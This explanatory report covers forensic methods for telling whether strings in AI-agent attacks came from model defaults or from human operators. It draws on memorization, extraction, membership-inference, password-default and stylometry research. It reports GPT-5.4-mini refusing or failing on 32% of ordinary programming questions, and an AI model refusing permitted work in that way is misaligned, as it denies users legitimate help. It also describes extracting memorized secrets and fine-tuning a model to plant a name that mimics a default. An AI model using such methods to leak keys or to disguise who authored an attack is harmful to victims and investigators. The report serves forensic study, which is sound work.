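The low figure for GPT-4.1 is mostly due to refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, and the researchers note that it may have memorized more than they could extract. It also sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier. An investigator who gets no result from a hosted model therefore can't tell whether the model never memorized the string or the provider's safeguards blocked it. Providers also withdraw models, so investigators should run such tests early and record the exact version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was no longer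 available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025.

### Reproduction that nobody asked for

An attacker's agent writes scripts and messages without anyone pressing it to recite text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large study of this situation. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary requests, such as to write a tutorial on changing a tyre, a film review or a short story. Because the companies don't disclose their training data, they compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text instead. They counted any stretch of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the web text, excluding anything supplied in the request.

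On average, such stretches made up from about 7% of a model's text (for Google's Gemini models) to just over 15% (for Claude 3 Opus). More than 70,000 real conversations with older models gave similar rates. The true rates are probably higher, because the web text ended in March 2022 and the models had also trained on newer and private material.

Fifty characters is short enough that some of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others appeared on only a handful of web pages. Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

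To separate memorization from coincidence, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. Overlap with existing text was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorization accounts for a good part of it. But the models also produced existing wording for the later events, without having seen the stories.

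Explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much existing text as creative writing, and encyclopedia-style articles averaged over 27%. Code was especially prone to reproduction. None of the requests explicitly asked for code, but some of the tutorials needed it, and six of the nine longest matches examined contained it. In one tutorial, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. The finding about code matters most to investigators because attack agents mainly write code and configuration files. But the models all date from 2024 and were answering single requests rather than working as agents, so the exact rates may not carry over.

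Aerni and colleagues ran the same comparison on 1,000 short stories, 4,388 film reviews and 1,000 explanations, all written by people and posted online after the models' training data ended. The median overlap was zero for all three kinds of text, so the typical person reproduced no stretch of 50 characters. The film reviews still averaged more than 7% overlap because a few people had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that matched the web text for at least 80% of their length, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

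People, then, rarely reproduce existing text when they compose, but some paste it wholesale. If a ransom note contains a distinctive sentence from an old blog post, the sentence more likely came from the model than from an operator writing in their own words. This comparison doesn't help with passwords, wallet addresses and shell commands, because people normally copy them. With these strings, an operator's behaviour is closer to that of the people who paste text than to that of the median writer.

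Telling a model to be original does not rule out recall either. When the researchers told models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for the Llama models fell from about 16% to about 6%, but the tested models still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) directly compared ordinary use with deliberate extraction. It used three models whose developers publish their training data, so every output could be checked against that data. When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4–0.9% of outputs contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the standard kind of extraction prompt, 9.0–13.6% did, which is at least ten times as often.

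The higher figure is not a ceiling, though. With no prompt, 41.4% of the outputs of OLMo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, contained a long passage from its training data. The ones the researchers inspected were mostly coding exercises and code. All three models were base models, which had not yet been trained further to become assistants, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to assistants without testing them.

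### Searching the training data itself

If the training data is public, an investigator can search it for the string. A tool called infini-gram makes this practical for trillions of tokens. It builds an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on infini-gram to trace a model's answers to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear there word for word, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, and retrieves documents that contain them.

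Such a search can show that a string was in the training data, how often it appeared and what surrounded it. The surrounding text can serve as a realistic prefix in the extraction test. Barmina and colleagues found that when one of their models recited a long passage, the passage had usually appeared many times in the training data.

But the method works only if the developer has released everything the model trained on. The leading commercial models fail this condition, as do most downloadable models, whose developers publish the weights but not the data. The data must also be indexed, which took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time for OLMo 3. For most attacks, an investigator has to search public web collections instead, as Aerni and colleagues did. Finding the string there shows that a developer could easily have collected it, but not finding it proves little, since the real training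 data may include licensed books, private code or users' conversations.

Exact search also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool worked on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source, because every changed name broke up the match. Agents often choose new names, so an investigator should search for the parts of a script least likely to change, such as error messages, comments and unusual constants.

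Extraction tests that require an exact match also miss some memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that allowing small deviations raised the share of Wikipedia passages researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. A near match to a configuration file may therefore be good evidence of memorization, but a near match to a password or wallet address is a different string and would need a separate explanation.

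### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour alone whether a text was in its training data. The tester typically measures the probability the model assigns to the text and treats a high probability as a sign that the model was trained on it. But simple or conventional text gets a high probability even when it wasn't in the training data, so the more reliable methods compare the model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

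In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that the usual methods for testing whether a text was in a large language model's training data barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes came from flawed tests, in which the texts from the training data were older than the texts outside it. A classifier could tell the two groups apart by date and topic without using the model.

Stronger methods have improved on this only modestly. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for one of the best-known techniques. In practical settings, the technique still scored a training text higher than an outside text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), which uses cleaned test data, one method identified 2.5 times as many training texts as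 chance on a very small Pythia model, but the advantage shrank on larger ones.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest experiment. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training after adding one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The original model, trained on the same data without these additions, was an ideal reference that outsiders would not normally have. Even so, their main method detected only 3.8% of the new documents added once, when set to falsely flag 1% of the documents left out.

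When this method flags a document, the likelihood ratio is 3.8 / 1 = 3.8 in favour of the document having been in the training data. When it does not flag the document, the ratio is 96.2 / 99 = 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. A refined score, with a separate threshold for each kind of source, caught 31.4% of the training documents, but it needed the same ideal reference model. Without any reference model, the methods did little better than chance.

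Results were much better for repeated documents and for whole collections. The method detected most papers once they had appeared between four and eight times. With a close reference model and comparable documents from outside the training data, 13 pairs were usually enough to detect training on a collection. This could help an investigator determine whether a model trained on a leaked toolkit or the archive of a criminal forum. It would help far less with a single account name, which has only a few tokens to measure.

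Membership inference is also less necessary in attribution than in copyright disputes. If the model can produce the string unprompted, the investigator doesn't need to infer that it was in the training data. If it can't, proving that the string was there wouldn't explain how it got into the attack.

### Strings that a model produces without having seen them

A successful completion does not always mean that the training data contained the string. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could reproduce exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

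For the sequences they checked, the researchers found near-copies that had escaped deletion. When they deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new models could still complete about 1% of the sequences. Many of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, where many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

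The 50-token length matters because most artifacts are shorter. Barmina and colleagues cite measurements on OLMo 2 32B in which the model completed ten-token endings from unseen text about a quarter as often as those from its training data. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.02% for unseen text and 0.74% for training text. A short match is therefore weak evidence of memorization if the string is easy to guess. Any model might produce *backup_admin*. But an equally short random key of 20 letters and digits is one of about 7 × 10^35 possibilities, so a model that produces a known key has almost certainly memorized it.

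Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* that a model can memorize access keys that developers accidentally published, and that outsiders find it hard to tell these from keys the model made up. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes the same risk for email addresses and phone numbers, which may reach users who never asked for them. A working key in an attack script may therefore belong to a stranger, like the social media addresses that Llama models produced.

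Liu and colleagues also made models learn texts that they never saw intact. They fine-tuned downloadable models (trained them a little further) on scrambled copies of a recent article, a blog post and a social media post. They changed the capitalization in some copies and replaced many of the tokens in others. Many of the models then produced the originals almost perfectly. An operator could likewise train a downloaded model to produce a chosen name, which would then appear without any instruction and look like a model default. If police seize the operator's copy of the model, they should test it alongside the public version.

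### Why publicity cuts both ways

Suppose an investigator has shown that a string was public and that the model can recall it. As with the MinIO login, publicity raises both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, because it makes the string easier for models to recall and for operators to find and copy. The number of search results for a string therefore doesn't show whether the string is evidence of a model's default or an operator's choice.

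What matters is whether publicity has raised one probability more than the other, and that depends on what the string is for. These figures are invented:

| Public string | Chance that the model supplies it if left open | Chance that an operator who specifies this item would choose it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default login in a product manual | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Account name from a popular tutorial | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
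| Software licence at the top of a throwaway attack script | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |

The login is by far the easiest for the model to recall, but it is the weakest evidence of a default, because attackers have every reason to try it too. The licence is much stronger evidence. Models often recite licences, and hardly anyone would ask for one in a script meant to run once on a victim's machine. (The agent might still have copied it from a file it read, which the investigator would have to check separately.)

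A long random string isn't in itself evidence that the model recalled it from training data. People can't remember such strings and models can, but an operator could simply have copied it. The string does point towards the model when an operator would have had no reason to look it up, or a strong reason to use something else. The documented Bitcoin address in the JADEPUFFER case is hard to attribute because it was easy to copy but may have belonged to a stranger, which would have given an operator a strong reason to use a different address.

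If a string appeared nowhere before the incident, the model can't have memorized it from public text. Either the operator supplied it, the agent found or generated it with a tool, or the model invented it. Some formats are easier to invent than others. A model can easily make up a ticket number such as CHG-4417, so its absence from the web is weak evidence of who chose it. A Bitcoin address is much harder to invent because it contains a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest to catch typing errors. In the traditional format, a made-up address would pass this check about once in four billion tries.

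A valid address that doesn't turn up in searches therefore suggests that it belongs to an operator's own wallet and that the model didn't memorize or invent it. This isn't conclusive, because an agent can create a wallet by running a program or copy an address from the victim's files, though the scripts and logs may show whether it did. The search may also have missed the string, since search engines handle long random strings poorly and the string may have appeared in closed forums or private code.

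One clue to whether a model recalled a public string or a person copied it is the string's age. If the documentation replaced an example password after the model's training data ended, a person who copied from the current page would have the new password, while the model would tend to recall the old one. The agents that identified themselves to decoy servers by the name of a retired model showed this tendency. An old value is still only moderate evidence of recall, because outdated tutorials stay online for years and a person could have copied from one.

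The text around the string is also evidence. An operator who takes a password from a tutorial usually copies only the password, while a model that recalls it may also reproduce the tutorial's variable names, the comment on the next line or the fictional company in the example. The operator could also have pasted the whole passage, or the agent could have opened the page during the attack. But if the network logs show no visit and the extra details serve no purpose in the script, recall is the better explanation.

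## Rerunning models to measure their defaults

A web search won't turn up an original for a habitual default, so the investigator has to measure the model's habits. In a replay test, the investigator runs candidate models many times on a reconstructed task that doesn't specify the disputed item, and counts how often the artifact appears. The share of runs that contain it estimates P(E | D), the probability of the artifact if the model supplied it by default. The test doesn't measure P(E | O), the probability that an operator would have chosen the same thing.

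### Setting up the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the candidate models and their exact versions. Network logs, a provider's records or a model file on a seized disk may settle this. Otherwise the investigator has to infer the model from the style of its prose or code.
2. Rebuild the task from the surviving record, up to the point where the artifact first appeared, and delete the artifact wherever it occurs.
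3. Write several versions of any missing instructions, from terse to detailed, and try them in more than one agent program.
4. Decide what counts as a hit before running anything. Count the exact string and, separately, near variants such as the same name with a different number at the end.
5. Run every combination many times, each time in a new conversation and with the files restored to their original state.
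6. Report the hits and the number of runs for each prompt, and give the range across prompts.

The investigator should delete every copy of the artifact, including those in files, logs and notes. Otherwise the agent may copy it from one of them, and the investigator would mistake the copying for a default. An agent that can search the web may also find the artifact in reports on the incident, and a model trained after those reports came out may have memorized it. The investigator should therefore keep such reports out of the agent's reach and prefer a version of the model from before the incident.

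The closest published design is from Ong and Vikati (2026). Their paper, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, examines which software products Anthropic's coding agent picks when nobody names one. They wrote 100 open requests, such as "i need a database, what should i use", with five wordings for each of 20 categories. For each of four starter projects, they ran the suitable requests three times on each of three models, restoring the project files after every request. This produced 2,430 responses.

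Some defaults were very strong. To test and release code automatically, the agent picked GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 answers, or 94% (95% interval 89–97%). On average, the choices were 76% stable across the five wordings. The project made more difference than the wording. For hosting, the agent always chose Vercel for the JavaScript projects, but it chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python one. Vercel's share across all projects was 77%, which doesn't describe either language. Similarly, an investigator who replays an attack on a Linux web server in an empty test folder could measure defaults that differ from the agent's defaults on the server.

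Ong and Vikati could not identify a main choice in 15% of responses, most often because the agent had asked a question or requested permission. They used Claude to extract the choices from the responses, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. A researcher counting account names or passwords can use an ordinary text search instead.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the artifact appears in none of 200 runs. If its true rate were q, the chance of this happening would be (1 − q)^200. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives

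q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so 1.5% is the upper 95% bound. With n runs and no hits, the bound is roughly 3/n, unless n is very small:

| Runs without a hit | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a low upper bound on the model's rate can leave a default as the better explanation. Suppose one in 10,000 operators who specify an account name would choose this one. If the model's rate is 0.015, the upper bound from the 200 runs, the likelihood ratio is 0.015 / 0.0001 = 150 in favour of a default. The true rate could also be zero, so an investigator who gets no hits knows only that the ratio is probably no higher than 150, and can't conclude that the operator chose the name.

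The formula assumes that all the runs use the same prompt. If 40 runs on each of five wordings produce 38, 36, 1, 0 and 0 hits, the pooled rate is 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, but none of the wordings has a rate near that. The investigator should report that the rate ranges from 0 to 95% depending on the wording. Narrowing this range would require better information about the real prompt, not more runs.

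### Passwords

The best measurements concern passwords. Irregular, an AI security company, sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation (*Vibe Password Generation*, 2026). The model produced only 30 distinct passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times (36%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 50%). A proper random generator would almost certainly not repeat a password of that length in 50 tries.

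Eight more of the 50 passwords start with the same eight characters as the most common password and then diverge, which brings the total to 26, or 52%. Another two match it except that the first letter is different and the last is missing.

The list also shows why an investigator should count whole strings. Irregular estimated from the frequency of characters at each position that the passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, equivalent to a random choice among 134 million. Yet one password made up over a third of the sample. The estimate is far too high because it treats each position as independent, while every password on the list that began with G continued with `7$kL9#m`.

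The results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The 50 runs used a temperature of 0.7. The model's most common choice appeared in all ten runs at 0 and in two of ten at 1, the highest setting for Claude. Investigators rarely know what temperature an attacker used, so they should test several.

A model's defaults can also depend on the agent software. Irregular had sent the 50 requests straight to the model. In Claude Code, which can run commands, the same model usually called a secure random generator, so the favourite password would hardly ever appear. But when the researchers changed "generate" to "suggest", the model went back to making up the password itself. In larger jobs, some coding agents made up passwords when nobody had mentioned one. A request for a "secure" database server often led to a properly random password, while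 a request for a database server followed by one for a root user could lead to a made-up password. Irregular describes these cases without counting them, so there is no agent figure to compare with the 36%.

In 2026, GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, extended the experiment to 40 models from 11 providers and collected 200 passwords from each model. The same six characters, `Gx#8dL`, appeared in 96% of the passwords from Llama 3.3 70B. The GPT-5 models reused fragments but never produced the same password twice, so searching their samples for an exact match would probably find nothing, even for a password the model had written. For such models, the investigator has to count the passwords that fit a pattern instead. The investigator also has to use the same pattern to estimate the operator's side of the ratio, because a looser pattern fits more of the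 passwords that people choose as well.

The two experiments show how much a default can shift with the set-up. In Irregular's list of 50 passwords from GPT-5.2, 21 begin with `vQ7!mZ`. GitGuardian found that string in only 6% of the same model's passwords. Irregular listed only the first password in each reply, which may explain part of the difference, and GitGuardian does not give its prompt.

The contrast is sharper with Claude Opus. In Irregular's set-up, 36% of the passwords Opus generated were identical. All 200 of GitGuardian's Opus passwords began with a lowercase letter, so none of them can have been the password that Irregular saw most often. An investigator who had only those 200 would have put that password's rate below 1.5%.

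GitGuardian also tried to identify which model had generated a given password. It built Markov chains for individual models and for providers. Each chain is a table of how likely each character is to follow the one before. On a fresh set containing only model-generated passwords, the chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. This is much better than guessing among dozens of models, and the errors tended to be between similar models.

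### Base rates

GitGuardian then applied the chains to 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. Using thresholds it considered conservative, it classified 28,000 of them, or 0.08%, as model-generated.

With so few flags among so many passwords, the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of passwords not from a model that the method flags by mistake. GitGuardian does not report this rate. A rate of 0.05% would produce 17,000 false flags, about 60% of all flags. A rate of 0.01% would produce 3,400, or 12%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 passwords known not to come from a model and finding no false flags.

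GitGuardian left out the xAI models because of such errors. These models often write passwords like `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`, and the chain built from them also matched weak passwords that people had chosen. GitGuardian also reports that 41 of about 8,700 code changes containing a password attributed to Anthropic's models list Claude as a co-author. This suggests that agents do write such passwords into code. It would support the classification as a whole only if a smaller share of changes containing other passwords listed Claude, and GitGuardian doesn't give that comparison.

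The same method could be much more useful for judging a single password from an attack. Suppose it flags half of all model-generated passwords and 0.05% of the others. A flag then multiplies the odds that a model generated the password by 0.5 / 0.0005 = 1,000. If those odds were 1 to 1,500 for a given password on GitHub, a flag would raise them to 1,000 to 1,500, and most flags would still be wrong. In an attack that an agent clearly carried out, the odds might start even, and a flag would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

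Even that would show only that a model wrote the password, not that the operator left the password unspecified. GitGuardian found model-style passwords in login details for databases and web services, and believes users had asked an AI for some of them.

### Stock secrets and invented packages

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) covers a wider variety of tasks. A researcher at Invicti, a web-security company, used a range of models to generate 20,656 web applications, varying the theme, programming framework and temperature. The string *supersecretkey* appeared in 1,182 of the applications (5.7%) and came from several models. Other common strings differed between models. For example, GPT-5's most common secret for signing login tokens was *supersecretjwt*.

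The 5.7% is an average over very different tasks, so the rate for any one prompt could be much higher or lower. Invicti attributes the pattern to training data full of example code with secrets written into it. If so, operators may type *supersecretkey* too, so it is weaker evidence of a default, as with the MinIO login.

Models also recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry, so anyone can check whether a recommended package existed at the time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a large experiment on invented packages with five newer models.

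In the original experiment, on models from 2023 and 2024, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so real defaults can be as uneven as in the example of the five wordings. Ten runs without the name also rule out little, because the model had already produced it once for each of those prompts. The researchers rightly didn't count that first appearance, since they had selected the prompt because of it. For the same reason, an investigator who picks an artifact because it appeared in an attack can't count that appearance as a hit.

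Churilov collected 199,840 answers to programming questions in April 2026, one per question from each of five models. The answers contained 2,282 invented names. All five models produced 104 of these. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names that both had invented by the number that at least one had invented. The results ranged from 0.17 to 0.34.

The highest overlap was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an overlap of only 0.18. So an investigator who can't test the right model shouldn't assume that another from the same company would produce the same names.

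Some of the 104 shared names are mistakes that a person could easily make. More than half are one character away from the name of a real package. Four others are modules that programmers use in their code but can't install separately, because they come inside a larger package. If an attack script contains one of these names, a person may well have written it.

Counting such names also requires care. An earlier version of the study reported 127 names shared by all five models. When Churilov checked every name against the live registries, he found that 26 of the earlier entries referred to real packages that have one name in the registry and another in code.

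### Answers that different models share

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models more broadly, giving each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity between pairs of answers, with identical answers scoring 1. The average similarity between a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

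These scores need a suitable comparison, and Jiang and colleagues compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be dissimilar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from the original study and compared those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, however, so some convergence remained.

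A high similarity score between a ransom note and a model's output is therefore not evidence that the model wrote the note. Counting specific content is better. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a river in a note would do little to show whether a model or a person chose the image.

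The wording of the request also matters here. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the researchers could classify. That share fell to about 35% when they told the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would write.

Two agents can also share a general habit but differ in the details. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their most frequent choices matched in 7 of 12 categories. In 6 of those 7, both agents most often wrote custom code instead of using an existing product, and two pieces of custom code may have little in common.

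Shared defaults make it harder to identify the model, but they can make it easier to decide whether the operator chose an artifact. If every plausible candidate model produces an account name in about 30% of runs, then P(E | D) is about 30% whichever model the operator used.

### When the model or the prompt is missing

If the candidates differ, the investigator has to weight them:

P(E | D) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

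Here each w is the probability that the attacker used a given model, and each r is that model's measured rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker used a model with a rate of 36%, a 30% chance of one with a rate of zero and a 20% chance of a model nobody has tested, such as a privately fine-tuned one. The first two contribute 18%. The untested model could contribute between 0% and 20%, so P(E | D) lies between 18% and 38%. Even if all the tested models had a rate of zero, P(E | D) could be as high as 20% because of the untested one.

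A newer version is a poor substitute for one the provider has withdrawn. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) repeated Ong and Vikati's requests on Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, and the most frequent choice changed in 6 of the 19 categories compared. The oldest of the earlier models had never written its own code for caching (storing results for reuse), while Fable 5 did so 57% of the time. Models from the same period agree more, but not completely. The most frequent choices of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, both trained on data up to January 2026, matched exactly on 80% of the prompts.

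A model's name does not always identify its version. Churilov requested DeepSeek's model by a general name that stood for V3.2 at the time, but data returned during the same period contained the name of a V4 model. Investigators should therefore save the model identifier returned with each response.

Refusals affect the results too. In Churilov's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the questions, although these were ordinary programming questions. Invented names made up 5.0% of the package names it mentioned, the highest share of the five models, but appeared in 2.2% of all its answers, the lowest share.

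The attacker's agent clearly did not refuse, so an investigator replaying the attack should calculate how often a behavior occurs from only the runs that reached the relevant step, and report refusals separately. This is still imperfect because those runs may not be typical. Describing the attack as routine administration would avoid some refusals, but it would also change the prompt. In Irregular's tests, a single verb was enough to change how an agent came up with a password.

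Sometimes so little of the prompt survives that the investigator has to guess its wording. If the artifact then appears often under some wordings and never under others, they can say the model could have supplied it, but they have no good basis for a numerical likelihood ratio.

### The operator's side of the ratio

Even a precise rate from the right model and prompt leaves P(E | O) to estimate, and for this the investigator needs to know how operators come up with such items. Nobody would think up `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, so it may seem that P(E | O) is practically zero. But an operator could have asked Claude for a password. Let r be the rate at which the model produces this one, and c the share of operators specifying a password who get it from the same model with a similar request. If no one else would ever use the string, then

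LR = r / (c × r) = 1 / c.

The measured rate cancels out of the ratio. If one operator in 50 gets passwords this way, the ratio is 50 whether the model produces the string in 36% of runs or in 3.6%. More runs can't improve this figure because it depends only on the operators' habits. Irregular published the string in February 2026, so operators can now copy it, and newer models may have memorized it.

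For account names and phrases, an investigator could count how often people used them in old code, leaked password lists or attack scripts from before AI agents. Those people may differ from today's operators, but newer collections may contain text that models wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues had this problem when they paid people online to answer three of their prompts. They suspected that AI had written most of the answers and did not use them.

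When no collection fits, the investigator can still state how common the choice would have to be among operators to change the conclusion. If a model supplies a particular account name in 30% of runs, the evidence favours a default as long as fewer than 30% of operators who specify a name would choose that one. If no more than 3% would, the evidence favours a default by at least a factor of ten. Someone who knows the criminal market can often judge whether the share could be as high as 3%, even if nobody knows whether it is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

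## Reading language and code style

A replay test needs a list of candidate models, and it can't show how often operators would choose a particular wording. The style of an agent's prose and code can help with both problems, by narrowing down which model wrote them and sometimes by preserving a detail from the operator. But analysts developed their methods for analyzing style on texts that people wrote themselves, and an operator who uses an agent may not have written any of what the victim receives.

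### How linguists compare texts

Forensic linguists compare a questioned text, such as a threatening letter, with texts the suspect is known to have written. *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (Coulthard, 2004) sets out the underlying theory that every speaker has an idiolect, a personal version of the language. A single word is weak evidence of who wrote a text because anyone can use it, but people differ in the combinations of words they habitually choose.

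Coulthard's best example is the Unabomber, who posted bombs between 1978 and 1995 and then sent newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto. After the Washington Post published it, a man told the FBI that it sounded like his brother, who used the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI found that the manifesto shared many words and phrases with the brother's earlier writing. A linguist for the defence objected that twelve of them, such as "clearly" and "moreover", would appear in any text that argued a case. The FBI then searched the web and found about 3 million documents containing at least one of the twelve. Only 69 contained all twelve, and every one was a copy of the manifesto.

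Coulthard nevertheless considers "linguistic fingerprint" a misleading term. A fingerprint contains everything needed to identify a person, while even a long text shows only part of a writer's idiolect. Most threatening letters are well under 200 words long. Linguists can still help because other evidence has usually reduced the suspects to fewer than a dozen, and often to two. Investigators of an online attack seldom have such a short list.

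Computers made it possible to count habits that readers don't notice. According to Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, the most successful features are the frequencies of function words, such as *the* and *of*, and of sequences of two to four characters. A standard measure called Delta combines such frequencies into a distance between two texts. For each of N common words, the analyst takes the word's frequency in a text, subtracts its average frequency in a larger collection and divides by the standard deviation. The result, z, shows how unusual the text's use of that word is. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the two texts:

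Δ(A, B) = (1/N) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

In Nini's two-word example, text A has z-scores of 5 for *the* and 1 for *of*, and text B has 1 and 4. The gaps are 4 and 3, so Delta, their mean, is 3.5. A small Delta suggests that the same person wrote both texts. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of words.

It is less clear why this works, since nobody deliberately writes *the* more often than other people. Nini draws on cognitive linguistics, the study of how the mind handles language, to build a theory that would explain it. The explanation matters in court because a method that nobody understands may be detecting the topic rather than the author. Researchers have also never found a feature that stays constant for an author across time and genres, and function words can depend more on the genre than on the author. An analyst who compares a ransom note with a suspect's chat messages may mostly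 be measuring how ransom notes differ from chat.

*The Influence of Background Data Size* (Ishihara, 2020) turns a distance into evidence by using a likelihood ratio to compare the explanation that one person wrote both texts with the explanation that two people did. *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features* (Ishihara, 2017) tested such ratios on chat messages by 115 people, taken from evidence in prosecutions of paedophiles. The method was wrong about 24% of the time with 500-word samples and about 6% of the time with 2,500-word samples.

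If errors were equally common in both directions, a match between the shorter samples would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.76 / 0.24 = 3, and a match between the longer ones about 0.94 / 0.06 = 16. A threatening letter of 200 words is shorter than any sample in the experiment. Tim Grant's *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* recommends validating the procedure for the question in each case, not a system in general. By that standard, a court could infer little about a method's accuracy on ransom notes from its error rates on chat logs.

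### How programmers differ

Programmers also have habits, such as how they name variables, where they put brackets and how they divide a task into functions. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on identifying programmers from their code. In 2015 Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced a set of features that included the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its statements fit together, which stays the same when variables are renamed or spacing is changed. Their method picked the right author from 1,600 entrants in Google's Code Jam programming contest 92% of the time. By 2021 Mohammed Abuhamad and colleagues had reached 92.3% with 8,903 programmers.

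These figures apply to programmers who weren't trying to hide their identity. In 2019 Erwin Quiring and colleagues wrote a program that makes small edits to code without changing what it does. The edits caused both Caliskan-Islam's method and an earlier method of Abuhamad's to misattribute the code in 99% of attempts.

Investigators often have only the compiled version of a piece of malware, in which the source code has been translated into instructions for the processor. Compiling removes the comments and layout, and usually most of the names. Some of the program's structure survives, such as which functions call which others. In 2011 Nathan Rosenblum and colleagues showed that some of the programmer's style survives too. Identifying the programmer from a compiled program is less accurate than from source code, but far better than chance.

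*Binary Malware Attribution using LLM Embeddings and Topological Data Analysis* (MacDonald, Ruparelia and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to 2,853 compiled malware samples that others had attributed to 12 hacking groups. The study's software turned each program back into approximate source code, then classified it by the content of its functions and the pattern of calls between them. It named the right group for 93.2% of the test samples, compared with 73% when it used only the pattern of calls.

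But an earlier method based only on which system functions a program uses had already reached 89% accuracy. A group that specialises in espionage needs different functions from one that extorts money, so much of the accuracy may come from what the programs do. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that purpose and authorship may be closely linked. If versions of the same program were in both the training and the test data, the software could also have scored well by recognising the program. The method also attributes a program only to a group, so it can't identify which member wrote it or whether that member used AI.

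### What changes when a model does the writing

If a suspect told an agent to write a ransom note, a linguist who compares the note with the suspect's own emails will find a poor match and may wrongly exclude the suspect. An innocent suspect who uses the same model to polish emails may match well. The comparison works correctly in both cases, but it detects the model's style.

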